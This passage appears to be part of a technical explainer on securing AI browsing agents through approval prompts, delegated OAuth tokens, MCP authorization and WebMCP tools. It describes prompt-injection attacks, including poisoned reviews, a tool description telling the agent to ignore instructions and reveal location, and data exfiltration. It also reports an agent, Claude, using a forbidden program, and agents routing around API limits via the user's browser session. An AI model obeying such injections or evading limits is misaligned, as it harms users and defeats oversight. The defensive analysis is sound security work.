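People also turn prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about coding agents and users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of the reports, actions went ahead on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt did not make the command's effect clear.

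### Counting the prompts

The number of prompts on the water-filter errand depends on what the user has to approve. Suppose the agent takes 11 actions. It opens the jug maker's site, finds the page for the user's jug, opens the shop, searches for the right model, opens the filter's page, adds the filter to the basket, goes to the checkout, places the order, downloads the receipt, opens the storage service and uploads the receipt.

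| Approval | Prompts | What the user can check | What she could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per action | 11 | Every step | A harmful step among the routine ones |
| Per task | 1 | The plan | The product and the price, which the agent has not chosen yet |
| Per risk class | 2, for the order and the upload | The steps that the software treats as risky | A risky step that the software takes for a routine one |

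If the user had to approve each action, five errands in a row would produce 55 prompts. After that many prompts, the testers in Anthropic's experiment were refusing only about one dangerous command in 20. A single prompt at the start is easier to take seriously, but a review that the agent reads after the user has approved the plan could still mislead it.

Approval by risk class puts the prompts where a mistake would do the most harm, but the number of prompts depends on how the software defines the classes. If it treats every submitted form as risky, the search, basket and checkout forms could raise the number from two to five.

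Chrome combines two of these approaches. The user reviews a plan and presses "Start Task", and Chrome then asks her about sensitive steps. She would see at least three prompts on this errand. According to Google, Gemini may share her personal information with the sites it chooses, so approving the plan can authorise more than she intends.

### Who shows the prompt

A site might know better than the browser which steps need a person, so it could send a signal to summon the user. One participant in the W3C session predicted that any signal meaning "please invoke a user" would turn out badly. A shop could use it to show the user special offers, or repeat the request until they gave in. Another participant, speaking as a publisher, said publishers have an incentive to give people with agents a bad experience. Constantly summoning the user would be an easy way to do that.

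If the site shows the confirmation on its own page, the agent can click "yes" itself, as one participant pointed out.

Both problems are smaller if the browser or the user's device shows the prompt, and shows it only for a specific action that is about to happen. The wording must not come from the page or the agent's model. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks in which the user approves something other than what she has read. In the paper's example, a button labelled "Save draft" sends 5,000 to a stranger's account. A prompt that takes its description from the button would describe this transfer as saving a draft.

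Their design works from the form that the browser is about to submit:

1. The browser reads the destination, payee and amount from the form itself.
2. It checks whether the user's request mentioned that payee and amount, and shows a warning if not.
3. It displays the details outside the page, where the site cannot change or hide them, with "Deny" as the default.
4. When the request leaves the browser, it compares the payee and amount with the ones she approved, and stops the request if either has changed.

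In tests on 24 scenarios, attacks succeeded in 68% to 100% of runs without this design, depending on the model, and in none with it. The agents completed 78% of the legitimate tasks. A simulated user answered the prompts, so the result shows that they contained enough information for a user to refuse the attacks, but real people might still approve them.

The browser also has to recognise the payee, which the design does by looking for form fields with names such as "to" or "iban", or for a value that is an email address. A hostile page could avoid detection by putting an account number in a field with another name. A shop could still interrupt the user too often by splitting its checkout into five forms, each of which would trigger a genuine prompt.

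An accurate description of the action may not be enough either, because the danger can lie in an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants to send her auditor only summary totals. An injected note leads the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, so an approval prompt that shows only these details gives her no reason to refuse.

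The researchers tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, who made 12 decisions each.

| The prompt shows | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
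| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The advantage of the last prompt over the log could be due to chance. The overall trend is clearer and suggests that people decide better when they know where the data came from. But half of the requests in the study were unsafe, far more than a user would meet in practice, and people who rarely see an attack may be less alert.

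Better prompts also take longer to read. At 33.2 seconds per approval, the user would need about six minutes to approve all 11 actions on the errand, which is enough time to buy the filter herself. Approving only the order and the upload would take about one minute.

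## Acting through APIs with delegated access tokens

An approval prompt protects the user only if she reads it carefully. With an access token, she approves a limited kind of access once, and the service's code enforces the limit on every later request. This requires the service to have an API, so suppose the shop accepts water filter orders through one.

### From request to revocation

Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, describe how an agent can get a token using OAuth largely as it already exists. Their document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the IETF. Its six authors work at companies that include Amazon Web Services, Okta and OpenAI. On the water-filter errand, the steps would be:

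1. The agent's software works out what access the task needs. The draft leaves open how it should do this.
2. The software opens the shop's authorisation server, which issues the shop's tokens, in the user's browser and requests that access.
3. The user logs in, preferably with a passkey, and approves.
4. The authorisation server sends a short code back to the agent's software through the browser.
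5. The software sends the code directly to the authorisation server and proves its own identity with a separate credential. It receives the access token in return.
6. The software attaches the token to each request. The shop's API checks it and then accepts or refuses the order.
7. The token expires, or the user withdraws access earlier.

The draft forbids giving the language model any credentials, so the software around the model must add the token to each request. An injected instruction therefore can't make the model reveal the token, but it can still make the model order the wrong thing, and the software will attach the token to that request too.

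In this design, a user's confirmation of a prompt in the agent's own app, such as "Place this order?", does not count as authorisation. If the order needs fresh approval, the authorisation server must obtain it, for example by sending a notification to the user's phone. Kasselman and colleagues acknowledge that the existing protocol for such notifications is poorly suited to approvals that become necessary mid-task.

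Withdrawing access may not take effect at once. If the token is a signed document, the shop's API can check it without contacting the authorisation server, and may keep accepting it after the user has withdrawn her approval. The API can avoid this by checking with the authorisation server that the token is still active, but this takes an extra request. Services can also notify each other of withdrawn access, but the draft makes subscribing to those notices optional.

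A short token lifetime is more dependable, because a withdrawn token that lasts 15 minutes can work for at most another 15. For longer tasks, the agent may hold a refresh token, which it exchanges for new access tokens without involving the user. To end the agent's access, the authorisation server must also cancel the refresh token, or the agent will use it to get another access token. An order that the agent has already placed still stands after the access token expires and the refresh token is cancelled.

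### Impersonation and delegation

An agent that orders through the user's logged-in browser impersonates her. The shop records the agent's orders as if she had placed them herself, so if she later disputes a purchase, the shop cannot tell whether she changed her mind or the agent made a mistake.

With delegation, the token identifies both the user and the agent. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), written for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, argues that delegation should replace impersonation because it is unclear who is accountable when an agent passes as its user. Delegation also lets the user withdraw one agent's access without changing her password or logging out elsewhere. The shop can apply stricter rules to agents, or block a faulty one without blocking the customers who use it.

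A token can name both the user and the agent in two common ways. Kasselman and colleagues put the user in the subject field and the agent in the client field, which identifies the program that requested the token. OAuth tokens often contain these fields already. Other designs add an actor field to identify whoever is using the delegated authority.

Either way, the agent's name is only as reliable as the process that assigned it. South criticises a scheme that early versions of MCP relied on, in which any program could register with a server and receive a client identity. The server then had many registered clients but no assurance about who ran them.

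### A token for the water filter

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework*, give a detailed example of a token for a shopping agent. A shorter version for the water-filter errand might look like this, with plain host names in place of full addresses:

```json
{
  "iss": "login.shop.example",
  "sub": "customer-4821",
  "aud": "orders.shop.example",
  "iat": 1791374400,
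  "exp": 1791375300,
  "act": { "sub": "errand-agent.example" },
  "authorization_details": [
    {
      "type": "purchase",
      "actions": ["place_order"],
      "merchant": "shop.example",
      "max_total": { "amount": "40.00", "currency": "USD" },
      "max_orders": 1
    }
  ]
}
```

| Field | Meaning here | What the shop's API does with it |
|---|---|---|
| iss (issuer) | The shop's authorisation server | Checks the token's signature against that server's public key |
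| sub (subject) | The user's account at the shop | Places the order on that account |
| aud (audience) | The shop's order API | Refuses the token if it names a different service |
| iat and exp (issue and expiry) | 12:00 and 12:15 UTC on 7 October 2026, in seconds since 1970 | Refuses the token after 12:15 |
| act (actor) | The agent | Records which agent placed the order |
| authorization_details | One order of up to $40 at this shop | Compares the order with the limit |

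The authorisation server signs the whole token, so an agent that changed 40 to 400 would invalidate the signature.

The last two fields come from OAuth extensions that the IETF has finished and published as RFCs. RFC 8693, on exchanging one token for another, defines the actor field, and RFC 9396, on detailed authorisation requests, defines the field for structured limits.

RFC 9396 sets the outer structure and lets each service define its own types of limit. This shop therefore chose the names "purchase" and "max_total" itself, and it also has to define what they mean. If a filter costs $38 and delivery costs $5, the order is within a $40 limit on goods but exceeds a $40 limit on the whole payment. Another shop might use different names, and the agent's software would have to support those too.

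The limit on the number of orders matters as much as the limit on the amount. Without it, the agent could place five orders of $39 each, totalling $195, and every one would be within the amount limit. To enforce the limit on orders, the shop has to keep a record of what the agent has bought with the token, because the token doesn't change when the agent uses it.

### Why ordinary scopes are too coarse

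Most OAuth services limit tokens by scope instead. A scope such as "send mail" lets the agent send messages but does not restrict the recipient or purpose, so an agent that can email the shop about a late delivery can also email the user's bank statements to a stranger. A scope for placing orders has the same weakness, since it covers a $4,000 order as well as a $4 one.

A service could define narrower scopes, but it would soon need too many. A mail service would need 300 scopes for each user to cover every combination of 100 contacts and three kinds of message. A structured limit avoids this because it contains values, such as an amount or a recipient's address, that the service can compare with the request.

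Liu, Zhu and colleagues go further and replace the list of values with a small program. The program is a policy in Rego, a language for access rules, and the shop's API runs it on each request. Their example allows only purchases of $50 or less made before 6 pm. Ordinary scopes can still set an outer limit on access, but they are optional.

None of these formats can express why the agent is sending a message. In Hossain and colleagues' example, a list of permitted recipients would not stop the agent from sending the right auditor full invoices instead of summary totals.

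Narrower limits also mean more approvals. If each token covers one order at one shop, the user has to approve a new token for every order, whereas a broad token might last for months. South expects users to face thousands of authorisation requests as agents spread, and to start approving them by reflex. Granting broad access in advance would avoid the requests but give the agent more authority than most tasks need.

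### Stolen tokens and chains of agents

Standards already exist or are in progress for several further protections. They deal mainly with theft and with agents that call other agents.

| Protection | What it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Short lifetime | Someone using an old token from a log or backup | Misuse before the token expires |
| Binding to a key | Someone using a copied token without the key | Misuse by the agent itself, whose software has the key |
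| Binding to one transaction | Reuse for a different order or amount | A bad order that the agent requested in the first place |
| Authority that can only shrink | A second agent doing what the first could not | Several agents together spending more than the limit |

An ordinary access token is a bearer token, which works for anyone who holds it. If the authorisation server binds the token to a key, the agent's software also has to sign its requests with a private key that it does not send. A thief who copies the token from a log cannot produce the signature. Kasselman and colleagues describe one such scheme, in which the software attaches a small, short-lived signed proof that is valid for only one message.

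Tokens can also leak inside a service. The shop's order API might call a payment system and a warehouse system, and pass the access token to both. An attacker who found the token in either system's logs could use it to start a new order or raise the amount. To prevent this, the order API can exchange the access token for a transaction token, which contains the details of a single order. Nobody can use the transaction token as an access token, and if the order is for $38, the payment system will refuse it for any other amount.

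The remaining protection concerns agents that pass work to other agents. The shopping agent might ask a specialist agent to find the right filter and order it. If A₀ is the set of actions that the user allowed and Aᵢ is the set that the *i*-th agent in the chain may perform, each set has to lie within the one before it:

A₀ ⊇ A₁ ⊇ A₂ ⊇ …

*Agent Operation Authorization* (Liu, Zhu and Krishnan, 2026) has the authorisation server check transfers of authority between agents. The first agent submits its token and requests a narrower one for the second agent. The server compares the request with the original token, signs a record of the transfer and adds it to the new token. A service that receives the new token can then trace the authority back to the user's approval.

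Two spending limits, such as $25 and $40, are easy to compare, but policies with many conditions are harder. The draft suggests that servers use ready-made templates, evaluate the policies with a rule engine or, in simple cases, compare lists of scopes.

The rule also does not limit combined spending. The shopping agent, which has a $40 limit, could give two helpers a $30 limit each. Each limit is lower than the agent's own, but together the helpers could spend $60. As with repeated orders, somebody has to keep a running total, which is difficult if the helpers buy from different shops. South warned in 2025 that chains of agents had no clear mechanism for narrowing authority at each step.

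### What MCP requires

Many agents reach services through MCP. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports over 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's developer kits. The revision released on 28 July 2026 changed several authorisation rules. According to Tabata's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (2026), these rules matter because an MCP deployment can involve several clients and servers in different organisations, so each party has to know which of the others issued a token and for whom.

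The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) applies OAuth to this situation. Suppose the agent wants to save the receipt through the storage service's MCP server:

1. The agent's client calls the server without a token. The server refuses, indicates which scope the call needs and points to a file that lists its authorisation server.
2. The client opens that authorisation server in the user's browser. The request includes a resource parameter, which contains the address of the MCP server that the token is for.
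3. The user approves, and the authorisation server returns a code. If the reply identifies its sender, the client has to check that this is the server it contacted. Otherwise, a malicious authorisation server could trick the client into sending it a code from an honest one.
4. The client exchanges the code for a token and sends the token with every call. The MCP server must reject any token that was not issued for it.

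If the client later needs more access, it repeats the process and requests its earlier scopes together with the new ones. This keeps the agent from losing access it still needs, but permissions accumulate. A client that first read files and later needed to write one ends up with a token for both, which it may keep for later tasks.

These rules have gaps. Authorisation is optional in MCP, and servers that run on the user's own computer normally take their credentials from that computer's settings. The resource parameter restricts a token only if the authorisation server supports the parameter. The tokens are also bearer tokens, which means anyone who obtains one can use it.

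The specification does not list RFC 8693 or RFC 9396 among the standards it builds on. An MCP server can therefore comply fully while using tokens that have no actor field and no spending limit. In *MCP's Auth Hardening*, the security vendor Tigera welcomes the July revision's fixes but notes that agent identity, delegation, audit and the authorisation of individual requests remain outside the specification.

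The revision improves how clients identify themselves. It retains open registration only for older servers and prefers a method in which the client's identifier is a web address that hosts a description of the client. An impostor would need to control that address. The method is weaker for programs that run on the user's computer, because one local program can pose as another.

### When a server passes on a token

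MCP servers often call another service's API. For example, a receipt-filing company might run an MCP server that saves files to a storage service. The simplest design would have the agent send its storage token to the MCP server, which would forward it to the storage service. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids this practice, known as token passthrough.

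One problem is that the receipt server accepts a token meant for another service, so it may also accept one that an attacker stole from an unrelated service. The attacker could then use the receipt server to extract files.

Forwarding also causes problems for the storage service, which receives a valid token from a company the token does not name. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains that the service's logs may attribute the request to the wrong party and that per-client rate limits can stop working. Anyone who breaks into the receipt server also gets tokens that work directly at the storage service.

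The correct design uses two tokens. The agent sends the receipt server a token whose audience is that server. The receipt server then saves the file using a separate token, issued by the storage service's authorisation server. When South wrote in 2025, MCP had not fully standardised how a server should get this second token, and developers often built their own solutions. Kasselman and colleagues recommend the token exchange defined in RFC 8693, or a related method if the two services have different authorisation servers.

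Even with separate tokens, the receipt server can become a confused deputy, like the compiler that overwrote its company's billing file. The attack requires the receipt server to use one fixed identity at the storage service for all its clients, while letting any client register with it:

1. The user connects her agent through the receipt server and approves access at the storage service, which stores a cookie in her browser so that it need not ask again.
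2. The attacker registers his own client with the receipt server and gives an address that he controls for the reply.
3. He sends the user a link that starts a new authorisation request for his client.
4. She clicks it. The storage service finds the cookie, recognises the receipt server's identity and skips the consent screen.
5. The receipt server sends its code to the attacker's address, and he exchanges it for a token that gives him access to her files through the receipt server.

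The user had approved the receipt server at the storage service, but she had never approved the attacker's client. MCP therefore requires a server of this kind to ask the user to approve each new client before contacting the other service. The server's consent page must name the client, list the access requested and show where the reply will go.

### Approval by an organisation

In a company with hundreds of employees and dozens of services, individual consent screens become a burden. An extension to MCP moves the consent decision to the company's identity provider, the system employees use to log in to their work applications. InfoQ (2026) reports that the extension is stable and that Anthropic, Microsoft and Okta have adopted it.

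Suppose the user is buying the filter for her office and wants to save the receipt in the company's storage. She has already logged in through her employer's identity provider. Her agent's client asks the provider for an identity assertion, which WorkOS, a company that sells login software, describes as a short-lived signed statement. The assertion confirms that this employee may let this client access this service with certain scopes. The provider issues it only if her employer's policy allows the connection. The client presents the assertion to the storage service's authorisation server, which checks it and issues its own access token without showing her a consent screen.

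*Identity Assertion Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2025) sets out the underlying method, which combines the token exchange of RFC 8693 with an existing way of using signed statements to request access. The IETF's OAuth working group has adopted the draft, which, according to WorkOS, reached version 04 in May 2026 but was not yet an RFC. The OpenID Foundation (2026) included the MCP extension in an event testing whether different vendors' products work together, and Atlassian has added the extension to its MCP server as a private beta.

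This method removes the consent screen that a misled agent might otherwise click through. It also gives administrators one place to withdraw an agent's access. However, an administrator approves an application for all future tasks, so an employee's agent may have access to the company's storage during tasks that do not involve it. An attacker could use a poisoned review to exploit that access without triggering any prompt from the storage service.

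The method also depends on an identity provider that all the services trust. A user's personal accounts at a shop and a storage service usually don't share a provider managed by an administrator, so she still has to approve each connection herself.

### Reusing standards or recording consent

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* and *Agent Operation Authorization* both aim to give agents limited authority of their own, but they differ on how much is missing from existing standards.

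Kasselman and colleagues think most of the necessary parts already exist. They treat an agent like any other program that runs on a server and needs an identity, and they explain how to combine OAuth with standards for identifying such programs. Their draft defines no new protocol, but it requires records to include the agent, the user, the action, the decision and the time. It leaves the format of access policies to each organisation and recommends against standardising it as part of this work.

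*Agent Operation Authorization* proposes new token fields for the policy and for evidence of consent. In its example, a user tells her agent to "Add something cheap to cart on Nov 11 night". The agent's software turns this into a policy with a $50 limit and sends it to the shop's authorisation server. The server shows her a plain-English sentence about adding items under $50 to the cart during the promotion. When she approves, the server adds a signed record of the sentence, her approval and the time to the token.

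Such a record could settle some disputes. If the user says she never agreed to $50, the shop can use it to show what the authorisation server displayed to her. If the agent misread "cheap", the record shows that its interpretation was on the screen when she approved it.

However, the signature proves only that the server displayed the sentence and received an approval, not that the sentence matches the policy. The draft's sample policy allows any transaction of $50 or less. It does not mention the cart, and it does not cap total spending over the 13.5 hours the sample token is valid. A person who approved the sentence might reasonably have expected tighter limits.

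The sample record describes the approval as a button click, which an agent in the user's browser could have made itself. The record is much stronger evidence that the user approved if the server also requires a passkey or asks the user to confirm on a separate device.

The audit trail may also lack the user's original words. The draft lists recording them as one of the trail's purposes, but it leaves her instruction out of the agent's request to the server and makes a reference to it optional. This protects her privacy, since the instruction might contain personal details that the shop doesn't need, but it makes it harder to tell later whether the agent misunderstood her.

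| Draft | What it adds | Limits on actions | Evidence of approval | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kasselman and colleagues | Guidance on combining existing standards | Scopes or detailed requests, with policies left to each organisation | Audit logs | Individual draft, version 03, July 2026 |
| Liu, Zhu and Krishnan | New token fields | A Rego policy that the user approves | A signed record of what the server displayed | Individual draft, version 02, March 2026, with an expiry date of 17 September |
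| Liu, Zhu and colleagues | A framework that joins several drafts | A Rego policy inside the RFC 9396 field | The same kind of signed record | Individual draft, version 00, July 2026 |

The third draft brings the two approaches closer together. The three people who wrote *Agent Operation Authorization* worked on it with Aaron Parecki of Okta, who also co-wrote the Kasselman draft. The third draft puts the policy and the evidence into the field that RFC 9396 already provides, and uses the actor field from RFC 8693. Companion drafts define the details. A token with a policy, a consent record and a chain of agents may be too long for the part of a web request that normally contains it, so the draft suggests replacing some of the contents with references that the service can look up.

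Unlike the identity assertion draft, none of these versions has the "draft-ietf" name that a document receives when an IETF working group adopts it. *Agent Operation Authorization* lists "oauth" as its working group and "Standards Track" as its intended status, but authors can choose both labels. An individual draft commits only its authors, so a shop that built its API around one might have to change the API later.

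### Purchases within the limit, and purchases outside the API

If the shop implements everything in the example token, the agent can place one order of up to $40 within 15 minutes, and a poisoned review can't make it spend more or buy from another shop. That is a far smaller risk than an open session at the user's bank.

The agent can still order a filter that doesn't fit the user's jug, or pay $39 for one that costs $25 elsewhere. Both orders have the right subject, actor, audience and amount, so the shop's API will accept them. The user could add a limit on the product, but she would first have to find out which filter she needs, which is part of the errand. She could also limit the delivery address, which would stop an attacker from having the filter sent to himself. Every such condition reduces the possible harm, but the API can only check whether an order meets the conditions it has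 received, not whether the user would want it. For larger purchases, signed payment mandates add more such conditions.

The token also restricts only requests that use it. South points out that agents that operate a browser bypass the controls on APIs. If the API rejects an order for a $60 filter and the agent also has access to the user's logged-in browser, the agent can open the shop's page and order the filter there with her session cookie. An agent may look for a way around an obstacle even without an attacker, as Claude did when it used a forbidden program to open a page. The $40 limit therefore holds only if the agent has the token and no session at the shop.

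## Tools that a web page offers to an agent

If a shop has no API for orders, an agent has to work through the shop's page in the user's logged-in browser. With WebMCP, the page can describe some of its functions as tools, so the agent can call a tool instead of looking for the right button.

Brosset (2026) describes WebMCP as joint work by Microsoft and Google. They develop it in the W3C's Web Machine Learning Community Group, whose draft, *WebMCP*, is not a W3C standard. Google opened an origin trial in Chrome 149, according to InfoQ's *WebMCP Standard Proposal for Agentic Web Actuation Now Available in Chrome* (2026). The trial lets sites that sign up use the unfinished feature with ordinary visitors.

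### A tool for the shop

Suppose the shop wants agents to be able to put a filter in the basket. Its page could run the following code, which uses the function names that Klepper and Beaufort (2026), in *Imperative API*, document for Chrome:

```js
await document.modelContext.registerTool({
  name: 'add_to_basket',
  description: 'Add a water filter to the basket. Does not place an order.',
  inputSchema: {
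    type: 'object',
    properties: {
      product: { type: 'string', description: 'Product number' },
      quantity: { type: 'integer', minimum: 1 }
    },
    required: ['product', 'quantity']
  },
  annotations: { readOnlyHint: false, consequentialHint: false },
  execute: async ({ product, quantity }) => {
    const reply = await fetch('/basket', {
      method: 'POST',
      body: JSON.stringify({ product, quantity })
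    });
    return reply.ok ? 'Added to basket.' : 'Could not add the product.';
  }
});
```

A call then takes five steps:

1. The page registers the tool, and the browser adds it to the page's list of tools.
2. The agent's software gets the list and gives the model each tool's name, description and input schema, which sets out the inputs and their types.
3. The model chooses `add_to_basket` and writes the inputs, for example a product number and a quantity of 1.
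4. The browser runs the `execute` function inside the page. The function sends a request to the shop's server, and the browser attaches the user's session cookie, as it does to the page's other requests.
5. The function returns a short text, which joins the model's context.

The model never receives the cookie, but the call has the user's full authority at the shop. The schema reduces mistakes because the agent no longer has to guess which box on the page is for the quantity. The shop's server still has to check each order and reject unreasonable ones, such as an order for a million filters.

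A page can add and remove tools as its state changes, so the shop could offer a `place_order` tool only at the checkout. A page that is slow to register its tools can signal the browser to wait up to ten seconds.

Tools offered by web pages could help designs in which an agent plans before it reads a page, because sites would supply the operations that Chow and colleagues had to write by hand for Baya. However, the agent has to open a page to find out which tools it offers, and the tool descriptions come from the site. The planner would therefore read text from the site before making its plan, which Baya's design avoids.

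The shop can also record that the filter was added to the basket through the tool rather than the ordinary button, because `execute` runs only when something calls the tool. It does not learn which agent made the call. At an August meeting of the community group, recorded in W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026), Yoav Weiss asked for a way to find out which agents a site's visitors use, so that developers know which ones to test with.

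### The HTML version, and the difference from MCP

The code above uses the imperative API, which is the JavaScript version of WebMCP. The declarative API is an HTML version that turns an ordinary form into a tool. Klepper and Beaufort (2026), in *Declarative API*, explain that the developer adds a name and a description to the form, and the browser treats the form's fields as the tool's inputs. The shop's search form might look like this:

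```html
<form toolname="search_filters"
      tooldescription="Search for water filters that fit a jug">
  <label>Jug model <input name="jug" required></label>
  <label>Highest price <input name="max_price" type="number"></label>
  <button>Search</button>
</form>
```

The user sees the same form as before. Another attribute, `toolautosubmit`, lets a call submit the form as well as fill it in.

WebMCP lets an open web page offer tools to an agent, each with a description and a schema. This idea of a tool comes from the Model Context Protocol, where a server provides the tools, but WebMCP is not a version of that protocol, despite its name.

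| | WebMCP in JavaScript | WebMCP in HTML | MCP server |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer writes | A function and a schema | Extra attributes on a form | A program that runs on a server |
| Where a call runs | In the open page | In the open page | On the server |
| Authority behind the call | The user's session | The user's session | Usually an access token |
| Works when the page is closed | No | No | Yes |
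| What the user can see | Whatever the function changes on the page | The form and its contents | Only what the agent shows her |

*How to add WebMCP tools to your website for AI agents* (Copes) recommends an API or an MCP server for tasks that should run without an open tab, and WebMCP for tasks that depend on what is in the tab, such as a half-filled basket.

The difference in authority matters more for security. Unlike a token with a spending limit, a WebMCP tool doesn't restrict the agent unless the shop writes a limit into the function. Even then, the agent can usually get around the limit by clicking through the page's own checkout.

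### Which sites can use a tool

The browser controls which sites can register and call tools on a page that contains frames. If the shop's checkout includes a frame from a payment company, that frame cannot register any tools by default. The permission that controls this, called `tools`, "defaults to self", as PPC Land puts it, so it covers only the page and frames from the page's own origin. The shop can extend it to the payment frame by adding `allow="tools"` to the frame.

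Even then, the shop's page cannot automatically use the payment company's tools. The payment company has to include the shop's origin in an option called `exposedTo`, and the shop has to name the payment company's origin when it requests the list of tools. The browser checks both, and no text on either page can change the result.

The community group modelled these rules on `postMessage`, which pages from different origins already use to exchange messages. At the group's May meeting, recorded in W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026), Reilly Grant said that explicitly requesting tools from other origins matters for an agent that runs inside a page, such as a shop's chat assistant, but not for one built into the browser.

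Scripts that the shop loads from other companies are harder to control. An analytics script on the shop's page runs with the shop's origin, so it could call `add_to_basket` or register a misleading tool. According to W3C (2026), the group had an open issue in April on protecting tools from such scripts. These scripts could already press the page's buttons without WebMCP, but WebMCP also lets a script address the agent as if it were the shop.

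None of these rules involves asking the user anything. The `tools` permission is a setting for developers, unlike the camera prompt, which lets the user decide. W3C TAG's *Incubation* (2026) records that in September Marcos Cáceres, who had also contributed to WebKit's position, said that a permission layer was still missing and that the people working on WebMCP knew it. The TAG (Technical Architecture Group) reviews proposals for their effect on the web as a whole.

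### Attacks through tools

Victor Huang of Microsoft set out the main threats in a presentation to the W3C in November 2025. *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP* (Huang, 2025) assumes that an agent may have the user's logins and personal details and carry information between sites.

A tool's description can contain an injection. In Huang's example, a weather tool's name field includes an instruction to ignore earlier instructions and reveal the user's location. The model reads this text to choose a tool, so the attack can begin before the agent calls anything. The page does not display the text, so the user cannot notice it.

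The result of a call can also contain an injection, even if the site isn't hostile. If the shop offers a tool that returns customer reviews, the tool will return the poisoned review along with the rest. Search Engine Journal points out that the shop's legitimate tool then delivers the attacker's instruction as if it came from the shop.

Attacks can also go from the agent to the site. If the shop passes a tool's input to its own chatbot, an instruction that the agent picked up elsewhere could mislead that chatbot. Huang also warns that other sites can target a useful tool. For example, a hostile page might get an agent to call a bank's password-reset tool.

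A tool may also request more personal information than it needs. Huang compares a dress search that takes a size and a price with one that also takes the shopper's age, location and pregnancy status. An agent that knows these details may fill them in to be helpful, and the site can build a profile of someone who hasn't logged in. In the *SPILLage* study, agents disclosed irrelevant details that no site had requested, so they may be even more likely to disclose details that a schema lists as inputs. A shopper would probably notice if a form for water filters included a question about pregnancy, but she doesn't see a tool's inputs unless the agent shows them to her.

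The input could also be a secret from another site. A hostile shop could define an input called "confirmation code from your latest email" instead of planting a request in a review. An agent that tried to complete the call would take the code from the user's mailbox and send it to the shop. A defence like SOPGuard would have to check tool inputs as well as typed text.

Finally, a tool may do something other than its description suggests. Huang gives the example of `finalizeCart`, which could mean showing the final basket or paying for it. If the user only wanted to see the basket and the tool pays for it, it is unclear whether the site or the agent is to blame. A dishonest shop could also make a tool called `preview_order` place the order. According to WebMCP's specification, there is "no guarantee that a WebMCP tool's declared intent matches its actual behavior". In a W3C discussion of this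 passage, Jones objected that an agent might charge goods to his card and leave him to pay for them. He wanted a separate layer that compares what a tool did with what the user intended.

A deceptive tool on the shop's page runs as the shop's own code, so it can misuse her account there, but under the same-origin policy it cannot read her mail by itself. A browser prompt before the purchase is harder to provide, because the design by Irshad and colleagues relies on the page's form, and a JavaScript tool can place an order without one.

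Dominic Farolino of Google, one of the proposal's main contacts, argued at a TAG meeting in August that most of these concerns apply to every agent that uses the web. A careless agent can type a social security number into a pizza site's ordinary form, and no interface that browsers offer to pages can prevent that. He wants agents and browsers to solve the problem, whether or not WebMCP succeeds. Matthew Atkinson of the TAG replied that adding WebMCP to the web platform would open the platform to agents, so WebMCP ought to improve on the present situation.

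Farolino is right that ordinary pages allow close equivalents, such as a misleading button or a form that asks for unnecessary details. But a person can see these, whereas a tool's description, inputs and result may pass between the page and the agent without appearing on the screen.

### What the annotations can enforce

A developer can attach four annotations to a tool. The site writes them, and the browser does not check whether they are true.

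| Annotation | What the site declares | What an agent or browser can do with it | If the declaration is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | Call it without asking the user | A tool that places orders runs without a prompt |
| `untrustedContentHint` | The result may contain text from outsiders | Separate or clean that text | The agent handles a poisoned review as the shop's own text |
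| `consequentialHint` | The call has serious or irreversible effects | Ask the user first | The agent orders without asking |
| `debugging` | The tool is for developers | Hide it from ordinary agents | An ordinary agent sees a tool meant for testing |

All four are false unless the site sets them. If the shop forgets to mark its search tool as read-only, the agent may ask the user an unnecessary question. Forgetting to mark `place_order` as consequential is more serious, because the agent then has one less reason to check with the user before placing an order.

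The hints can still support an enforceable limit. While the agent is only comparing filters, its software could withhold every tool that lacks the read-only hint. At the group's May meeting, Huang said that software could apply such a limit deterministically. Johann Hofmann took a similar view and said the hints were not meant for the model, since the group was designing for a setting in which "we trust the model less". If the shop has labelled its tools honestly, a poisoned review cannot make the agent call `place_order`, because the agent doesn't have that tool. The limit offers no protection if the shop lies, and the browser would also have to stop the agent from pressing the order button on the page.

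The group struggled to decide what the hint for risky actions should indicate. One option was whether the user can reverse the action. Drafting an email is reversible and sending it is not, but members disagreed over how to classify a calendar invitation sent to other people. Chrome's documentation now uses `consequentialHint` and gives booking a flight, transferring money and deleting data as examples.

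The draft also let a tool pause and involve the user through the `requestUserInteraction` function. For example, an order tool could show the user a checkout form halfway through the call. The page presents the form itself, and the agent receives only the final result, as Brandon Walderman of Microsoft explained in May. Benjamin VanderSloot wanted a guarantee that the user would always see such a request, and he warned that an abusive site could keep making them. The group agreed to work out a design that would also work for agents outside the browser. Until a guarantee exists, honest sites can use the function to involve the user, but its use doesn't prove that the user approved anything.

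### WebKit's case for better markup

On 11 June 2026, WebKit, the engine behind Apple's Safari, formally opposed WebMCP. Mike Wyrzykowski explained the team's position, according to *Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users* (Grigsby, 2026). The team argues that if an agent struggles to use a page, the page's markup is deficient, and developers should fix it in HTML and ARIA. ARIA is a set of attributes that identify a control and its state to assistive software, such as a screen reader.

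Suppose the shop's button for adding a filter is a picture of a basket with no label. A blind customer cannot tell what it does, and an agent may not be able to either. If the shop labels the button "Add to basket", both can use it. If the shop registers the `add_to_basket` tool instead, the agent can add the filter, but the blind customer still cannot tell what the button does.

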